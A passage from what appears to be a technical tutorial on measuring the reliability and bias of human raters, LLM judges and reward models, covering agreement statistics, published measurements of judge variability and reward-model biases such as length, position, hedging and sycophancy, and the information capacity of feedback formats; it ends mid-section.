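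Repeatability does put a ceiling on accuracy. A rater with the same accuracy a on every pair repeats itself with probability a² + (1 − a)², and if accuracy varies between pairs, the repeat rate can only be higher. A rater who repeats a share s of its answers therefore has an accuracy of at most

(1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

For H, this upper limit on accuracy is 89%, and an evaluator could calculate it without an expert. Consistency sets no lower limit on accuracy, because a rater can repeat every answer and be wrong every time.

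### How consistent people are about their preferences

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

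The researchers then tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, but the evidence for that choice is weak. The 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, even before accounting for all the comparisons coming from ten people. Participants who switched to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so they might have looked more consistent if they had been forced to choose one of the pair.

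If a 74% repeat rate came from a forced choice, then by the formula above, a model could correctly predict at most about 85% of these people's choices. The reward model predicted 72.8%, so inconsistent labels probably don't account for all of its errors.

Few preference data sets allow even this check. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the most widely used ones rarely show anyone the same output twice. They instead compared the scores that the same person gave to similar items in PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified, because the items were not identical.

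Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common such behaviour is, but they do suggest some causes:

- In 25 cases the person seemed to have no opinion to report, as with the greeting.
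- In 14 the person seemed to form an opinion on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive.
- Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Averaging that person's choices estimates the preference more precisely. If someone has no preference, averaging still gives a more precise number, but that number doesn't measure a preference.

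Dropping inconsistent annotators also changes the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, but they leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. The scale could explain part of the difference in ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

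### Correcting agreement for chance

Two raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters chose independently, each at its own usual rates. In the running example, the expert picks the longer response in 60% of pairs and R picks it in 70%, so pₑ = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. R's kappa with the expert is therefore (0.78 − 0.54) / 0.46 = 0.52. H picks the longer response in 54% of pairs, and H's kappa with the expert is 0.43. With 100 pairs, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.09.

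These values depend on how we name the options. If the responses were shown in random order and we instead record whether each rater picked the first one, everyone picks "first" about half the time, so pₑ is 0.5. The kappas become 0.56 and 0.44, although no judgment has changed.

Kappa also depends heavily on base rates. Suppose two raters check 100 responses. Both say "yes" to 90, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater saying "yes" to five of them. They agree on 90% of the responses, but each says "yes" 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05.

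Two raters can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa of 0 if they give nearly all items the same answer. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should use a remembered preference, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly controlled. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but their kappa was 0. On another question, they agreed on 99.25% of items, and their kappa was 0.985 because their answers were split between the options.

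The effect also appears in less extreme data. If two raters are each right on 90% of "yes" items and 90% of "no" items, and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time whatever the mix of items. But their kappa is 0.64 when half the items are "yes" items and 0.25 when only 5% are. A low kappa on lopsided data may therefore only mean that the sample had too few items of one kind to test whether the raters can tell the two kinds apart. Adding more items of the rare kind then helps more than replacing the raters, and reporting raw agreement and base rates alongside kappa lets readers see the problem.

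Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing judgments and to rating scales:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between judgments of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between judgments drawn at random from the whole data set. For choices, a disagreement counts as 1. For numerical ratings, it can be the squared difference, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. Alpha pools the raters' base rates, while kappa keeps them separate. This makes little difference here, since R's alpha with the expert is also 0.52. Like kappa, alpha is sensitive to base rates.

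For scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_noise)

*CyclicJudge* estimated variances for GPT-5.2's scores that add up to 1.613, of which 0.71 comes from differences between questions and between responses. The ICC for a single judge is therefore 0.71/1.613 = 0.44. If one judge scores all the items and only their ranking matters, we can leave V_raters (0.339) out of the formula, which gives 0.56.

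An ICC can measure repeatability or agreement, depending on what counts as a rater. *The Coin Flip Judge?* treats each rerun of one judge as a separate rater, so its ICC can't detect differences between judges.

### What averaging gains

Averaging the scores of k raters leaves the differences between items alone and divides the rest of the variance by k. If one rater's reliability (its ICC) is ρ, and we set the total variance to 1, the average has reliability ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

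reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For the five judges in *CyclicJudge*, this raises the reliability from 0.44 to 0.80.

The average of several raters' scores can be much more reliable than one rater's scores. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 and an ICC of 0.996. The ICC describes the average of all nine, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts it from the pairwise correlation. These annotators were consistent with one another, but nine annotators with a pairwise correlation of only 0.5 would still have an ICC of 0.90.

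*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people feel about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and estimated people's preferences among ad placements in each half. The reliability was 0.975 for ads with a label and 0.966 for ads without one. The overall preferences are therefore stable, but a single annotator's judgments may be much less so.

An error that all the raters share counts as a real difference between items, so it raises the reliability of the average even though it makes the average less accurate.

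### How much people agree on preference data

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured human agreement on 20 data sets as part of a test of whether an LLM can replace a human rater. Five of the data sets record preferences between two AI outputs or designs. The last column below applies the Spearman–Brown formula to their alphas to calculate how many people's judgments must be averaged to reach a reliability of 0.8.

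| Data set | What people compare | Judgments per item | Alpha | People needed for 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | Two text responses | 4 | 0.28 | 11 |
| T2I-DPO | Two generated images | 8 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Vibe-Arena | Two landing pages | 15 | 0.12 | 30 |
| T2V-Preference | Two generated videos | 74–90 | 0.04 | 96 |
| TTS-Preference | Two synthetic voices | 15 | 0.01 | About 400 |

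None of these data sets has enough judgments per item to reach 0.8. When two options are equally popular overall, an alpha of 0.12 means that two people agree about 56% of the time, and an alpha of 0.01 means that they agree barely more often than chance. People agree far more when the question has a more definite answer. In the same collection, alpha was 0.88 for naming the object in a picture.

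Agreement is higher in other preference data. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of responses, which would be a kappa of about 0.6 if the choices were evenly split. On the same assumption, the experts in the previous section, who agreed on about 70% of comparisons between competent pieces of work, would have a kappa of about 0.4. Agreement varies partly because some outputs are closer in quality than others, and even careful listeners tend to disagree about two nearly equal voices.

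Agreement also depends on the format of the question. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had panels of five annotators judge 612 pairs of images. Their Fleiss's kappa (the version for more than two raters) averaged 0.373 when they chose between the images directly, and 0.306 when they scored each image separately and the researchers turned the scores into choices.

Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before testing an LLM as a replacement for human annotators. Alpha can be low because annotators are careless or because careful annotators have different tastes, and the only way to tell which is to ask the same people the same questions again.

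### How LLM judges vary

In 2023, two Stanford projects compared the variability of people and LLM judges. AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback, randomly reversed its LLM judges' choices 25% of the time so they would vary more like real annotators. AlpacaEval, a later benchmark, published a table of many raters' bias and variance, measured on about 650 pairs of responses with four human judgments each.

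| Rater | Matches the human majority | "Bias" | "Variance" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 65.7% | 0% | 34.3% |
| AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge | 69.2% | 28.4% | 14.6% |
| Rule: pick the longer response | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% |

"Bias" in this table is how often a rater's most common verdict differs from the most common human verdict, so it includes all repeatable error, whether or not the error leans in one direction. By this definition, people have zero bias. "Variance" is how often one verdict differs from the most common of the other three. The GPT-4 judge had a larger bias than people did, but it matched the majority more often than one person did because its variance was lower.

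However, the variances are not directly comparable, because GPT-4's comes from rerunning one judge, while the human variance comes from comparing different people and so includes their differences in taste. AlpacaEval also shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so a judge's preference for the first response counted as variance, whereas with a fixed order it would have counted as bias.

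Later measurements show that LLM judges still contradict themselves. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran three judges three times each on MT-Bench and computed each judge's alpha across its own runs, which was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Qwen gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Using five runs made no significant difference, as expected, because alpha describes the reliability of a single run and extra runs only estimate it more precisely.

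*The Coin Flip Judge?* also had its two judges, both smaller OpenAI models, choose between the same two responses 50 times for each question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. The rate was 6% or less for half of the questions and above 20% for 28% of them. Two runs on the same question would disagree between 14% and 24% of the time on average, because either run can be the one that differs from the majority. The paper's estimate of about one in seven is at the low end of that range. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict. As in AlpacaEval, the order of the responses varied between runs, so some of this variation comes from a preference for one position. Setting the temperature to zero, where a model is meant to pick its most likely output every time, reduced the changes but didn't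 eliminate them.

A judge's decisions can also vary with the prompt's wording, and rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal this variation. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured it for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge judged each item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. The drop in agreement due to rewording is the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts minus its agreement across the two wordings. Without the subtraction, random error would be mistaken for sensitivity to wording.

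The subtraction can make a judge that answers at random look perfectly robust to rewording. On a two-way choice, such a judge agrees with itself half the time whether or not the wording changes, so the difference is zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges that repeat less than 90% of their verdicts. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks they tested. The drop was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about three times the next largest, and remained the largest after the researchers collapsed the scale to two levels.

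The choice of judge can matter more than the prompt. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), 24 of one judge model's 300 verdicts changed when a new prompt asked for its reasoning before the verdict, though some might also have changed on a rerun with the same prompt. Its verdicts under the two prompts matched 92% of the time, while they matched those of other judge models 77% to 90% of the time.

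### How reward models vary

A reward model that always gives the same output for the same input would still have turned out differently if its developer had trained it with another random seed or another sample of human judgments. The seed sets details such as the order of the training data. Errors that repeat on every call can therefore vary randomly between training runs.

Suppose someone retrains R with a new seed, and the new model is equally accurate and makes the same choice as R on 90 of the 100 pairs. By the same calculation as for H, the random variance is 0.10 / 2 = 0.05, out of a total of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.17. About 29% of R's error variance would then come from random differences between training runs, and averaging several retrained models could reduce that part. Another test is to paraphrase a response without changing its content. If the score changes, part of it depends on wording,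 which rescoring the original text would not show.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five different seeds. Its scores on *RewardBench 2* varied by about 0.011 overall and by 0.072 in one category, which the paper links to subtle differences between responses. If two reward models were each trained only once, a gap of that size between their scores could be due to chance.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4, which is a standard deviation of over two points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a two-point shift turns an even choice into an 88% preference. Part of this variance may come from constant offsets between the models, which don't affect their preferences, so the variance of the score gap between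 two responses to the same prompt would be more informative. The ten models also shared a partly trained base, so reward models trained separately from the start might differ more.

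## Errors that lean one way (systematic bias)

The repeatable error b in the measurement model can have several causes. To describe the ones that lean in one direction, we can split b into parts:

b = leniency + β × feature + source or group effect + remainder

The remainder covers repeatable errors with no overall direction, such as misread sarcasm. The other terms correspond to four kinds of bias:

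- Leniency and severity are constant offsets. A lenient rater scores everything a point too high, or passes answers that should fail. The offset cancels when the rater compares two responses, so it mainly affects absolute scores and pass rates.
- A pull towards a feature raises the score of any response that has the feature, such as length, first position, bullet points or a confident tone. Its strength is β.
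- Self-preference is extra credit for the rater's own outputs, or for outputs from the same family of models.
- Some biases differ by group or topic. A rater might be harsher on medical questions than on cooking questions, or mark down any response that mentions a particular religion.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve biases. Seven concern the surface of a response: its length, cited authorities, formatting, assertiveness, flattery, emotional tone and specific-looking details. Three more are position, gender cues and race cues. The last two come from the text around the responses, which may include a claim that 90% of people prefer a particular response, or a "wait, let me think" between the responses that makes the later one look like the result of reflection.

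Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error. A judge is biased if its verdict changes with something irrelevant to the task while response quality stays the same. Someone still has to decide what is irrelevant for each task, because extra length can improve a tutorial even though it is a flaw when the task calls for a one-line answer.

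### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Suppose two raters both add β points for each extra hundred words. This shared bias cancels when we subtract one rater's score from the other's, so the amount they disagree by doesn't depend on β.

A bias that raters share can raise an agreement coefficient. If quality and each rater's random error both have a variance of 1, the intraclass correlation is 1/2. If the raters also share a bias that has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with quality, the intraclass correlation rises to 2/3, but the fraction of the variance in each rater's scores that comes from quality falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

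Reward models seem to share leanings. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts by how great they are, then compared the results with rankings from a website where volunteers vote on the same items. On Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, the models averaged 0.55 with each other and 0.29 with people. Some of the gap may not be error, because the volunteers don't represent people in general and they saw pictures. Comparing the models only with each other would not reveal the gap.

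Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found a similar pattern in a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They compared it with an earlier version that had not yet been trained on a large set of human choices between chatbot answers. After that training, the reward model still scored the response people had rejected higher in 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled the same pairs separately, agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may share a bias, or the human labels on those pairs may be wrong. Revel and colleagues think ambiguous pairs explain part of the result.

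One rater can also pass its bias on to another. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found, in an experiment with 410 annotators, that people who saw an LLM's suggested labels often adopted them. Scoring models against these assisted labels raised their F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) by as much as 0.56 for some labels, even though the models had not improved.

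To find a shared bias, an evaluator needs a reference that doesn't share it, or an experiment that changes the suspected feature directly.

### Changing one thing at a time

Position is the easiest feature to test because swapping two responses doesn't change their content. The evaluator shows each pair in both orders and counts how often the rater picks the same response twice, the first position twice, or the second position twice.

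Suppose the crowd rater H judges the 100 pairs of the running example again in reverse order. H picks the same response both times in 74 pairs, the first one shown both times in 19, and the second one shown both times in 7. If H has no position bias and picks response A with probability p, then H picks the first position twice with probability p(1 − p), and the second position twice with the same probability. Random error should therefore split the 26 changed answers about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 19 to 7 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence that H favours the first position.

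When H relabelled the pairs earlier in the same order, 20 answers changed, so the 26 changes are not all due to position. The imbalance between 19 and 7 is better evidence of position bias than the total.

Features such as length or tone are harder to isolate, because rewriting a response can change several things at once. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a procedure with four steps:

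1. A language model rewrites a response so that it has more of one feature, such as length.
2. The model rewrites the new version to remove the feature again. Both versions have now been through a rewrite, so side effects of rewriting are more likely to cancel.
3. The rater compares the two rewritten versions. The evaluator counts how often it picks the one with more of the feature.
4. People judge the same pairs, and the evaluator compares their choices with the rater's.

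Step 4 is important because people may like the feature too. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three LLM judges on 100 questions for each of five features. The models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the wordier version, but the list figure overstates the bias because people usually preferred lists too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of list pairs. For both jargon and vague wording, they disagreed with it in more than half of the pairs.

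A disagreement rate includes noise as well as bias, and a rater that chose at random would disagree with the majority half the time. Comparing how often models and people pick the altered version shows which way the models lean. For the reward models, the gap between these two rates averaged 20.5 percentage points across the five features. The LLM judges picked the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

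Even a careful rewrite meant to change one feature of an answer may change others. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of added length, the longer answer about exercise also adds details about jogging and cortisol, so a rater might reasonably prefer it for the extra information.

Zhou and colleagues guard against such changes by having a strong model check that the better response is still better after they add the biasing feature. They count only pairs that the judge originally got right, so that they don't mistake errors it was already making for bias from the added feature. Random error remains, so the evaluator also needs to rerun some unedited pairs for comparison, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did when they tested rewording.

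### Comparing accuracy across strata

An evaluator who has reference labels can look for bias without editing the items. The evaluator divides the items into groups, or strata, by a feature of the correct answer, computes the rater's accuracy in each group, and tests whether the accuracies differ.

The reward model R in the running example has an accuracy of 90% on the 60 pairs where the longer response is better and 60% on the other 40. If R were equally accurate on both, the best estimate of its accuracy would be the overall 78%, and the difference between the groups would have a standard error of

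√(0.78 × 0.22 × (1/60 + 1/40)) = 0.085

The difference of 0.30 is about 3.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 4 times in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.47, so R is clearly biased, but the size of the bias is uncertain.

H's accuracies are 72% and 73%, but the interval around that difference extends about 18 points either way. H could therefore have a substantial length bias that 100 pairs are too few to detect.

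Another reasonable test, the exact version of McNemar's test, gives a weaker result for R. R picks the longer response in 70 pairs and the expert does in 60. The difference comes from R's 22 errors, of which 16 favour the longer response and 6 the shorter. If each error were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would have probability 0.05.

The p-values differ because the tests have different null hypotheses. One is that R is as likely to be right when the longer response is better as when the shorter one is (equal accuracy). The other is that R chooses the longer response as often as the expert does (equal picks).

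A rater can satisfy one hypothesis, equal accuracy or equal picks, and violate the other. Suppose a rater is right on 80% of both kinds of pair. It wrongly picks the shorter response in 12 of the 60 pairs where the longer is better, and the longer response in 8 of the other 40, so it picks the longer response 56 times against the expert's 60. Now suppose R keeps its accuracies of 90% and 60% on a new set of 100 pairs, in 80 of which the longer response is better. R would pick the longer response 72 + 8 = 80 times, as often as the expert, so the equal-picks test would not detect the 30-point gap in accuracy.

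Equal accuracy is the better hypothesis for describing the rater because it doesn't depend on the mix of pairs. Equal picks is more useful for testing whether a wordy system won too many comparisons on this particular set. An evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results, to avoid reporting only the smaller p-value.

A correlation between a rater's choices and length doesn't establish bias under either hypothesis. The expert prefers the longer response in 60 of the 100 pairs, so a rater that was always right would favour longer responses too. Testing R's 70 picks of the longer response against an even 50 would give z = 4, but the expert's choices show half of that excess over 50. A lack of correlation doesn't rule out bias either. A rater that picked the longer response exactly half the time would show no correlation with length, but on this set it would be picking the longer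 response less often than it should.

Unequal accuracy can also arise because some pairs are harder than others. If the shorter response tends to win only narrowly, the pairs it wins are harder, and even an unbiased rater would get more of them wrong. A rough check is to compare R with H, whose accuracy is about the same on both kinds of pair. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation for R's gap.

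Evaluators sometimes test only the stratum where they expect errors. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, uses a test set of pairs in which people preferred one response although the other was at least 1.3 times longer and had at least as much formatting. R would score about 60% on such a set, and so would a weak rater with no length bias. To tell them apart, the evaluator also needs comparable pairs in which people preferred the longer response.

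The same design can detect biases that vary by topic or group, though each group needs enough labels. With ten pairs per topic, an accuracy of 78% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), which covers three LLMs on six annotation tasks, shows why collecting the extra labels can be worthwhile. Some models avoided harmful labels and others applied them too often, while all of them softened strong political stances towards neutral. The paper recommends measuring errors separately for each correct label, because average accuracy can hide errors in opposite directions.

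### A regression that separates several causes

Stratifying by length, topic and source at once soon leaves too few items in each group. A regression instead estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends this approach for LLM judges.

Take scores from 1 to 10. The regression assumes that each score reflects a position φ on a continuous hidden scale, which cutpoints c₁ to c₉ divide into ten categories:

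P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cⱼ − φ))

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

The grader variable is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for the human, and the system variable is +1 for system A and −1 for system B. The judge's leniency relative to the human is therefore 2β₁, and A's advantage over B is 2β₂. The cutpoints matter because the step from 5 to 6 on a rubric may not be the same improvement as the step from 9 to 10.

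Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional researcher and simulated scores. In one example she and an LLM judge grade 100 answers, two for each of 50 questions. The judge turns out to be stricter than she is, and system A better than system B. Further terms test for other biases:

| Question | What to add to the regression |
| --- | --- |
| Does a judge favour its own model's outputs? | A separate effect for each combination of judge and system |
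| Do LLM judges as a group differ from people? | An average leniency for each group, with individual graders varying around it |
| Do graders disagree about particular questions? | A separate effect for each combination of grader and question |
| Do graders favour longer responses? | The difference in length, with a separate slope for each grader |

Measuring self-preference requires at least two judges and two systems. If judge A rates its own system above system B, its system may be better, so the evaluator checks whether judge A's gap is larger than judge B's. A larger gap isn't conclusive. In *CyclicJudge*, Qwen gave itself a higher score than Claude gave it, but Qwen also scored every other model about as high.

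The LLM judge's length slope also needs to be compared with a human's. Dubois and colleagues interpret a positive slope for the judge as length bias, but their equation doesn't include a measure of each response's quality, so the slope may be positive because longer responses are better. Subtracting the human's slope from the judge's gives stronger evidence of length bias, provided that the human has none.

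The regression can also help explain why an agreement coefficient is low. In one simulation, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which suggests that the graders can't agree on anything. When Dubois and colleagues subtract each grader's estimated leniency and recompute alpha, it rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from constant differences in leniency. Alpha alone can't distinguish these differences from random error. All the data in these examples are simulated, so they demonstrate the method but aren't evidence about how real judges behave.

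A simplified version of the regression fits the running example. Let v be +1 if the expert prefers the longer response and −1 if the expert prefers the shorter, and let

log-odds that the rater picks the longer response = a + d × v

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). R picks the longer response 90% of the time when v is +1 and 40% of the time when v is −1, which gives log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum is a = 0.90, and half their difference is d = 1.30. For H, a is −0.02 and d is 0.95. R's larger d means that it follows the expert more closely than H does, and its positive a means that it favours longer responses. R's estimated a is about 3.3 standard errors from 0, the value it would have if R were equally accurate for both values of v.

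The bias a regression finds in a reward model can depend heavily on which predictors it includes. Christian and colleagues gave their ten reward models every word or word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?". On that question, all ten scored common words significantly higher. But common English words are more often positive, and when the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone, the effect remained significant in only two models. When the question was about the worst thing ever, controlling for tone raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight. A bias towards common words therefore seems real in some models, but the regression that ignored tone exaggerated it for the positive question.

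Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features and regressed the reward on those labels. The earlier version of the OpenAssistant model gave harmless texts 0.85 points less than harmful ones, but after training on the human choices, the model gave them 2.09 points more. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Part of the remaining bonus may be justified, because eloquent answers can be better in ways that a yes-or-no label for helpfulness doesn't capture.

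### Experiments on people

An experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) shows how confident wording can hide mistakes from human raters. The researchers instructed language models to answer in different styles. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

| Style the model was told to use | Answers crowdworkers marked as having factual errors | Answers the researchers marked |
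| --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. If every answer the crowdworkers marked as faulty was in fact faulty, they caught about 57% of the faulty cautious answers and 9% of the faulty assertive ones.

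The style instructions also changed the content. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the crowdworkers' figures alone would not have shown a bias. The evidence of bias comes from comparing those figures with the researchers' own checks, which covered only about 50 to 60 answers per style and were done by the same people who were testing the hypothesis. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although the evidence for its direction is fairly convincing.

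In a related experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers agreed reasonably well about factual errors, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64. But when Hosking and colleagues showed them some answers that belonged to a different prompt, they marked these as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression of these answers seems to have affected how the crowdworkers judged the facts.

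People can also be too lenient with text that is mostly accurate. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), five LLM judges checked summaries that human annotators had labelled faithful to their sources. All five judges flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the data set. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unfaithful. The researchers reviewed only summaries that people had passed, so they could find lenient errors but not harsh ones, and can't tell whether people are too lenient overall.

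### Experiments on reward models

Recent reward models still have several of these biases, though not always in the familiar direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the top scorers on *RewardBench 2*. To test for length bias, it used school mathematics problems, where a correct answer stays correct when padded. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer almost three times as long.

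An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding. All five models failed this test. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for length. An evaluator who tested only for a preference for longer answers would have missed the newer models' bias against length.

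Hedging had a more consistent effect. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. Like Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, they overrated confident answers. On multiple-choice questions, the position of an answer changed the results by 2% to 28%.

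To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model answered correctly, then added the user's own suggestion to the question.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Over 99% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

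DeBERTa abandoned a correct answer in 40% of cases even when the user endorsed it (right-hand column), so some of its changes may be a reaction to any added text. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never did this, so its 58% in the other column is much clearer evidence of deference to the user.

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlate weakly with how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The researchers regard this as a bias towards familiar styles, but the test didn't control for quality, so some of those styles may belong to better answers.

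Group biases can appear even in one-word answers. In Christian and colleagues' comparison with the voting website, people ranked "Black people" about 203rd of the more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,591st on average. The researchers suggest that names of groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe responses that reward models learn to score low. Reward models rarely score single words without context, so the gap may differ in size for full answers.

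Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that features such as length, flattery and confidence correlate with each other and with quality, so a reward model that can no longer rely on length may rely more on flattery or confidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the response with the unwanted feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, which the original models already favoured less than people did.

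Fein and colleagues reduced the length, hedging and position biases by subtracting the direction for each one from the reward model's internal activations. The same method didn't work for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Developers therefore need to retest for every bias after correcting one, and to include cases where a feature such as agreement deserves credit.

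## How much a rating can say (expressiveness)

Even a rater who makes no errors can report only what the rating format allows. In the running example, the expert picked the better response in all 100 pairs, but those choices don't show how much better each one was, or why. A reward model has a similar limit because it gives each response only one number.

### The capacity of a format

Metz and colleagues sort feedback formats by how many options they offer: two, a larger whole number, or infinitely many. Information theory turns the number of options into bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a rater uses option i in a share pᵢ of judgments, each judgment carries on average

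H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits

With k options, H is largest when the rater uses all of them equally often, and it then equals log₂ k.

| Format | Options | Maximum per judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick one of two responses | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pick one or call it a tie | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Rate one response from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Pick one, as slightly better, better or much better | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Rate one response from 1 to 5 on five attributes | 3,125 | 11.6 bits |
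| Write a critique | Practically unlimited | No fixed limit |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also describes a demonstration, in which a person shows the system what to do, as a choice from the set of all possible behaviours. A larger set of options doesn't always make feedback more useful. In eight simple simulated worlds, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found that demonstrations were the best feedback to request early, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning it.

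Raters often leave part of a scale unused. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, more than 85% of annotators' ratings on a five-point scale were a 1 or a 5. The scale therefore worked much like a yes-or-no question, and a rating carried at most 1.7 bits on average.

### Capacity and noise

A rater who answers at random uses every option equally often, so a high H doesn't mean the ratings are informative. Mutual information measures the useful part, which is H for the rater's judgments minus the average H that remains once we know the reference label.

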